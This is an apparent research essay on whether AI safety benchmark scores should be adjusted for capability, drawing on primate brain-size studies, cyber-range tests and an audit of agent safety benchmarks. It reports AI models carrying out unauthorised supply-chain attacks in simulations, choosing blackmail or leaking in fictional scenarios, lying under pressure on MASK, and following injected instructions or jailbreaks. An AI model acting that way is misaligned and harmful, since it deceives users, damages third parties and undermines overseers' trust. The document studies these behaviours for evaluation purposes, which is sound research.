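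Now suppose the reference models attempt harm in 1.5% of cases regardless of their ability. Multiplying 1.5% by a model's ability gives the harm we would expect from it:

| Model | Propensity | Ability | Actual harm | Expected harm | Actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.15% | 1.33 |
| N | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.67 |

Model M causes a third more harm than expected for its ability, and Model N causes a third less. An adjusted score would therefore rank N as safer, although N causes four times as much harm as M.

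Ability cancels out of the last column because it multiplies both the actual and the expected harm, leaving each model's propensity divided by 1.5%. Adjusting harm for ability has therefore turned a measure of harm back into a measure of propensity. Model N is eight times as likely as Model M to succeed, so to cause no more harm than M, it would have to attempt harm in at most 0.25% of cases, an eighth of M's rate.

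Multiplying a model's average attempt rate by its average ability can also understate the harm if the model makes its attempts where it is more likely to succeed. Suppose a model would certainly succeed in half of all situations and certainly fail in the other half, so its average ability is 50%. If it attempts harm in 1% of cases at random, it causes harm in 0.5%. If it makes the same number of attempts but only where it would succeed, it causes harm in 1%. A more capable model is probably better at telling these situations apart, so a low attempt rate may be less reassuring than it looks.

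OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that capability and propensity can rise together. In tests by the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate on simulated attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At these rates, the newer model would have to attempt attacks less than half as often to cause no more harm. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it depends on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results come from different tests, so we can't multiply them to get a rate of harm, but neither suggests that lower propensity is making up for greater capability.

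### Why safety thresholds use absolute levels

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would require stronger precautions. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't include the model's other abilities or those of its rivals.

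An absolute level makes sense here because a target is no harder to attack when the attacker is good at other things. A model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous to the hospital if its hacking is only average for a system that also does excellent mathematics.

AISI tested this kind of ability in late 2026 with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. These were the results:

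| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on a much easier network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI believes the new results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

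Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Switching off the safeguards is still the right way to test against this kind of threshold. A criminal who has bypassed a model's safeguards will order an attack every time, so the model's propensity no longer offers any protection and the expected harm depends only on its ability. The test shows how much harm could result if the safeguards failed, which a company needs to know when deciding how strong to make them.

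An adjusted score would be a poor substitute for the threshold. If every leading company released a model that could solve Zero Energy, the models' adjusted scores would still average zero after the baseline was refitted.

A developer could also improve an adjusted score by making its model better at skills unrelated to the risk. Say the safety score is the percentage of hacking tasks a model fails, and the score expected from its capability is 50 − 20 × capability index. A model with an index of 1 that fails 30% of the tasks has an adjusted score of 0. If its developer improves its translation and video skills enough to raise the index to 1.5, and it still fails 30% of the hacking tasks, the expected score drops to 20 and the adjusted score rises to +10, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

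### Absolute and relative brain size

Biologists have also had to ask whether an adjusted measure predicts what they care about. Many used EQ or brain-size residuals as a stand-in for intelligence, on the theory that an animal needs a certain amount of brain to run its body and can use the rest to think.

In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues tested this idea on nonhuman primates. They took estimates of general cognitive ability from an earlier meta-analysis of experiments on different kinds of primate, and compared how well various measures of brain size predicted them. Absolute brain size was the best predictor, while EQ and residuals from body size were only weakly related to cognitive ability. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, a review of the field, describes the finding as so counterintuitive that Deaner and colleagues put it in their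 title.

The measures can rank capuchin monkeys and gorillas differently. A 3-kilogram capuchin has a brain of about 70 grams, and a 120-kilogram gorilla has one of about 490 grams. Jerison's formula gives the capuchin an EQ of 2.8 and the gorilla 1.7. But gorillas generally do better on cognitive tests, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites the pair as a case that EQ fails to explain.

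Later work has mostly agreed that EQ predicts cognitive ability poorly, but not that absolute brain size is enough on its own. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, studies consistently find that either absolute brain size or the neocortex ratio predicts cognitive ability best. The neocortex ratio compares the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in perception and reasoning, with the rest of the brain. Since this is also a relative measure, the evidence counts mainly against adjusting for body size, not against every kind of size adjustment.

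Even adjusting for body size has some support. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that of two species with equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have the cognitive advantage, because its body needs less of the brain's capacity. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* reports that brain size is related to cognitive test performance in a regression that controls for body mass, which in effect compares brains at equal body size.

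These results are compatible if running a body takes some brain, but much less than EQ implies. The slope of cognitive equivalence described earlier supports the same view. Its formula allots less than 1 gram of brain to the capuchin's body and less than 2 grams to the gorilla's, so the brain left for cognition is almost equal to absolute brain size.

There is still no agreed way to correct for body size. *Why big brains?* notes that a low EQ may only mean that a species' body has grown recently, and it cites evidence that brain size in carnivores has lagged behind body size over evolutionary time. Researchers have not found this lag in primates. Wartel and colleagues found that conclusions about why primates have large brains also depend on which predictors the regression includes, and they describe inconsistent results as the rule in this field.

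Deaner and colleagues had separate estimates of primates' cognitive ability, so they could test the raw and adjusted measures against the outcome itself. Their result doesn't show which measure to use for AI, because it concerns a different outcome. We could settle that question with the same kind of test, by checking whether raw or adjusted safety scores better predict the harm that models cause in use. If the harm requires skill, the propensity formula gives a reason to expect that adjusting for that skill would make the predictions worse.

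### What adjustment can show about developers

Adjustment is more useful for judging a developer's methods than for judging how dangerous its current model is. If a company's models score well above the baseline, scale alone doesn't explain their scores, and other developers may want to find out what does. The cause isn't necessarily the company's safety training.

Of the two invented models, Model N causes more harm than Model M today, but only because it is more able. Suppose both developers expect their next models to succeed in 90% of harmful attempts. If each new model has the same propensity as its predecessor, the next M will cause harm in 1.8% of cases and the next N in 0.9%. Someone choosing a training method for the next generation should therefore prefer N's, even though M is the safer model to use now.

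This forecast depends on propensity staying the same as ability grows. That may not hold, since in the GPT-6 Astra results the more able model also attempted certain attacks more often. This is another reason for developers to train models of several sizes on the same safety data.

Adjusted scores can also help a buyer who has already decided how much capability a job requires. A hospital that needs a model to summarise complicated medical records can't choose a much weaker one just because it is harmless. Among the models good enough for the job, a comparison at equal capability helps identify the safer ones. The hospital should still look at their absolute rates of harm, because even the safest of them may not be safe enough to use.

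## What adjusted scores have predicted, and designs that need no adjustment

No one seems to have tested whether raw or adjusted safety scores better predict the harm that models cause in use. The 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* came closest, testing whether adjusted scores on some safety benchmarks predict behaviour on other tests.

### What the audit measured

The auditors ran up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025, on four safety benchmarks for agents. R-Judge is the record-labelling test described earlier. The other three require the model to act as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant malicious instructions in what the agent reads and test whether it follows them. AgentHarm gives the agent 44 harmful tasks directly and measures how much of each it completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to analyse.

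For capability, the auditors averaged each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. They then calculated partial correlations between the safety scores and three outside measures. If s is the safety score, o the outside measure and c capability, the formula for ordinary correlations is

partial correlation = (r_so − r_sc × r_oc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_oc²))

Suppose the safety score and the outside measure each correlate at 0.6 with capability. They will then correlate at 0.36 with each other even if nothing else connects them, and the formula gives a partial correlation of zero. (The auditors worked with ranks instead of raw scores, but the idea is the same.)

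The first outside measure was success on 40 retail tasks that involve several exchanges with a user. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions set in fictional scenarios. The third was resistance to 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates. These were the results:

| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
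|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (no adjustment) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records recognised (adjusted) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent (adjusted) | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm (adjusted) | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

No adjusted safety score had a detectable relation with task success, as one would hope, since a safety score with capability removed shouldn't predict how well a model does its job. But the audit could easily have missed a relation. With 18 models, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The 95% interval for the correlation between adjusted AgentHarm scores and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so models that do well on AgentHarm for their capability could be much worse at ordinary work, or slightly better.

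### The one strong correlation

Of the nine pairings of a benchmark with an outside measure, only AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance had a correlation that chance couldn't easily explain (+0.72 across 19 models). When the auditors resampled whole developers instead of single models, to allow for similarities among models from the same developer, the 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their agreement gives us more confidence in the tests but is little evidence that either one predicts a different kind of harm.

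The adjustment also contributed little. Capability correlates at only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance, and across the 18 models whose scores the audit lists, AgentHarm has a rank correlation of about 0.12 with GPQA. With both correlations this small, the formula above changes almost nothing, so the raw AgentHarm score would probably have predicted jailbreak resistance just as well.

The result also depends on two models that have no AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90.

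The weaker correlations depend on how one scores the benchmark. Across the 18 models with results for all three benchmarks, R-Judge's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks is +0.41 if the R-Judge score is the share of safe records that a model recognises, but −0.46 if it is the share of unsafe records. Neither is statistically significant, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from them.

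All three outside measures are themselves tests, so even a perfect correlation with them wouldn't show that adjusted scores predict behavior outside tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world.

### Correlations that vanish in a larger panel

Across 18 models, the raw correlation between recognising safe records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm was +0.02. The auditors had at first thought there was a trade-off, because the correlation across seven models was −0.64. But when they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The figure for 18 models isn't stable either, since leaving out a single developer can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

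Something similar happened to the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks. It was −0.44 across 21 models, which would mean that more capable models tended to behave worse. The auditors predicted that adding 19 models would bring the correlation for the whole set to between −0.20 and +0.25. It was −0.16 for the whole set and +0.07 for the added models alone. But the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the true correlation may not have changed.

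A shift of this size can materially change a model's adjusted score. If the two figures were correlations between standardised scores, they would be the slopes of the two baselines. For a model two standard deviations above average in capability, the first baseline would predict a safety score of −0.88 and the second −0.32. The model's adjusted score would therefore fall by 0.56 standard deviations when the panel grew, even though its behaviour had not changed.

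### Slopes within developers, gaps between them

The enlarged panel had enough models from six developers to calculate a separate correlation between capability and safety for each:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
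| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The averages, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 and +0.26. These figures are very rough. Four models would fall into perfect order, in one direction or the other, one time in twelve by chance, so Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. The table still counts against estimating one slope within developers and using it to compare them, because that method requires developers to share a slope, and here even the sign doesn't clearly match across developers.

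Safety scores differ widely between developers' models of similar capability. OpenAI's o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 all have a capability score of about 0.8, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Among the more capable models in the panel, jailbreak resistance ranges from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

I think this is the most useful result in the audit. Models with equal knowledge can differ in safety, so a buyer can choose a safer one without giving up knowledge. The gaps may not come from the developers' safety training, because models with equal exam marks may also differ in how well they plan or use tools.

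### Failures that count as safe

AgentHarm's safety score is one minus the share of each harmful task that the agent completes. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore gets the same credit as one that refuses. The small Llama-3.1-8B has the highest safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA score. We can't determine from the safety score alone how much of it comes from failed attempts rather than refusals.

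The auditors checked whether failed attempts could explain the +0.72 correlation with jailbreak resistance. They had a second grader, a Gemini model, count only refusals, and used that figure in place of the official score. The correlation fell to +0.67, so failed attempts explain little of it.

InjecAgent has a similar problem with garbled replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid output on only 116 of 300 items, while o3-mini gave one on all 300. The score for Llama-3.1-8B then depends on what one does with the other 184:

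| Treatment of invalid outputs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 31.9% | 71.0% |
| Count them as safe | 73.7% | 71.3% |
| Count them as successful attacks | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Across 21 models, the share of valid outputs correlates with capability at 0.55. A safety score that counts invalid outputs as safe will therefore overstate the safety of weak models. Adjusting for MMLU and GPQA doesn't fix this, because neither tests whether a model can call a tool correctly.

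R-Judge's official score can even reward a model for making no judgement. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged records that are truly unsafe with the share of unsafe records that the model flags. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records (π) is 0.527, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Adjusting for capability would make this error worse. F1 rises with capability (its correlation with MMLU is 0.76), so a very weak model is expected to score low, and if it always answered "unsafe", it would look remarkably safe for its capability.

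### Calibration error instead of the Brier score

Some benchmarks avoid these problems by controlling for capability in the measurement itself. The simplest example measures calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time.

Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. If c is the stated confidence and p(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

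Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c) × (1 − p(c))

The first part is the calibration error. The second part, called the refinement term, shrinks to zero as a model comes to answer everything correctly. Take two invented models. One gets 60% of answers right and always states 60% confidence. The other gets 90% right and always states 99%:

first model: 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

second model: 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.098

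The second model has a much better Brier score, though it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. To measure calibration alone, drop the refinement term and take the square root of the remaining term. The result is the root-mean-square calibration error, which is 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the second.

Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations with accuracy were 98.5% and 15.2%. They consider the Brier score acceptable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but misleading for comparing different models.

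Researchers can calculate calibration error from a single model's answers, without a baseline, reference group or capability index. Calibration error also doesn't reset to zero when every developer improves, unlike scores measured against a refitted baseline.

The control isn't complete, though. If models always claim to be 100% sure, their calibration error depends only on their accuracy. It equals one minus accuracy, so it falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The low correlation of 20.1% may therefore not hold outside this sample, and researchers should check it again on new models. Calibration error also doesn't measure how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The invented model that always states 60% has a perfect score, but it states the same confidence for every answer, so nobody can use that confidence to identify a particular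 mistake.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Honesty tests have the same problem as calibration tests. A false statement from a model may be a lie or a mistake, and stronger models make fewer mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by finding out what the model believes before judging what it says.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that someone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, with two further questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, which include asking for made-up statistics and asking the model to continue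 a draft that already contains falsehoods. Another model then extracts what the tested model claimed. The scores are:

accuracy: does the belief match the truth?

honesty: does the statement match the belief?

A model that sincerely states a false belief is thus honest but inaccurate, and a model with accurate beliefs can still lie. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, though both models are now old. The automatic grading agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

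MASK removes ignorance as an explanation for false statements, but its honesty scores are still related to capability. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. I don't see this as a flaw in itself. If larger models do lie more under pressure, users need to know, and adjusting the scores for capability would remove that information.

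Some of the −59.9% may come from the scoring, however. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition. The researchers found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. If two models both lie in half of the cases where they have a consistent belief, but one has such beliefs in 60% of cases and the other in 90%, their honesty scores are 70% and 55%. Counting only the cases with a consistent belief would remove this difference, and the researchers do so in one of their follow-up analyses.

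Evasion also counts as not lying, so a model that refused to answer anything under pressure would get a perfect score. No model in the published comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an honesty score of about 73%, must therefore have evaded the question or shown no stable belief in at least 27% of cases.

### One model, before and after

To find out whether a safety method works, a developer can test the same model with and without it instead of using a baseline. The two versions share a developer, a size and nearly all their training, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Relative robustness in image classification works this way, and so does the comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its unfiltered version.

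Ren, Agarwal and colleagues used this design to test two ways of making models more honest. The first adds an instruction to be truthful before every prompt. The second, called LoRRA, trains small add-on weights that push the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when someone asks it to be honest. These were the gains in honesty score:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
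| Instruction to be truthful | +12.2% | +8.8% |
| LoRRA | +6.6% | +13.1% |

The instruction worked better on the smaller model, and LoRRA worked better on the larger one. This could be chance, since there is only one pair of results for each model, but an effect measured on one model may not carry over to another. A developer should repeat the comparison on several models, and ideally repeat the training run too, because two runs of the same recipe can differ.

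The developer still has to measure capability in both versions, but doesn't have to subtract it from the safety score. They can report the changes in capability and safety and let readers judge the trade-off. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a similar comparison of the model before and after fitting a classifier to ImageNet on top of it. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Either result alone would give a poor idea of what the extra training did.

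Researchers can also hold the training data constant while varying the training method. CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers both in learning from captions and in the pictures it learns from, and adjusting for accuracy can't separate the two. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports training both kinds of model on the same captioned pictures from ImageNet. The CLIP-style models were no more robust than the ordinary classifiers, so captions alone don't explain CLIP's advantage.

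Outsiders rarely have the earlier version of a commercial model, which is also a problem for relative robustness. And a buyer can't use a before-and-after comparison to judge which of two companies' models is safer.

### Have norms of adjustment been weak?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability over norms that ask researchers to adjust ordinary benchmark scores afterwards or to compare methods only on the same model. They argue that such norms have historically been weak. If a score rises with capability and becomes popular, developers will be tempted to improve it by building a stronger model, and the adjustment will be forgotten.

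Their main example comes from image classification. Early work on corrupted pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones, used measures that controlled for capability. They say later work drifted towards tests that correlate more strongly with capability, citing the CLIP paper.

The CLIP paper is a poor example of a lost norm, because it adjusts for capability by reporting effective robustness and gives 95% intervals for the fitted line. Ren and colleagues are right that the tests became more entangled with capability. They put the correlation between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-A, one of the seven tests the CLIP paper uses, at 97.9%.

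Reporting effective robustness remained the norm in this field for several years. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) uses effective robustness to compare models trained on different collections of captioned pictures, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) says that studies of CLIP's robustness typically report it. Ren and colleagues mention that in another field, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, researchers commonly hold the model constant.

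The argument looks stronger for companies that publish results about their own language models. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, which behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test, is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. They mention removing general ability from benchmark scores only as future work, which suggests adjustment was not yet routine for language models in 2026.

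I suspect the difference comes from who chooses the metric. Academics who study robustness share a set of standard classifiers, and reviewers can ask how a new method compares with them. A company announcing a product has no such reviewer. If so, built-in controls help less than Ren and colleagues hope, because a company can also choose the Brier score over calibration error, or report accuracy and call it honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* gives an example of the latter from 2023, when Anthropic defined its honesty tests as checking for "accurate and factual information".

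### What a sound report contains

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass rates, typically without a confidence interval, and that only 34% state which risks they don't cover.

An adjusted score needs more documentation than a raw one, because it depends on more choices. Here is a report for DeepSeek-V3 on R-Judge, using the baseline fitted earlier to the audit's data:

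| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 85% balanced accuracy on 571 records |
| Capability | 59.1% on GPQA, as published by the developer |
| Baseline | 47.7 + 0.436 × GPQA, by least squares |
| Reference group | 18 models from eight developers, released in 2024 and 2025 |
| Adjusted score | +11.5 points |
| 95% interval for an ordinary model | ±18.1 points |
| Intended decision | Choosing a model to check records of other agents' actions |

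The entry should name the grader used for the raw score. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five safety benchmarks and graded the answers to each one's prompts with all five benchmarks' grading methods. For one set of prompts, the same answers were 97% unsafe by the benchmark's own method and about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe by the others. Across 13 models, changing the grading method typically moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though they call this suggestive because they tested so few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one finance model in the middle moved across nine positions. Every model in the reference group therefore needs the same grader, or some residuals will reflect the grader instead of the model. The entry should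 also include how invalid outputs and failed attempts were handled.

The intended decision determines which of the other entries matter. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between the benchmarks' intended and actual usefulness for evaluating deployed systems. For someone choosing a model to check agents' records, the raw score is the relevant one, and DeepSeek-V3's 85% is the highest of the 18. Someone deciding whether its training is worth copying needs the adjusted score, which at +11.5 is well within the range of ordinary models.

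If the decision concerns harm to the public, the report should also estimate how often the situation comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on one kind of request by that kind's share of real requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, so the expected failure rates are about 1 in 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. This assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which a developer could check against its own records.

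Finally, the report should name related risks that the score leaves out. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the 18 models at telling safe records from unsafe ones, but it chose blackmail or leaking in 81% of its own decisions in the audit's fictional scenarios.
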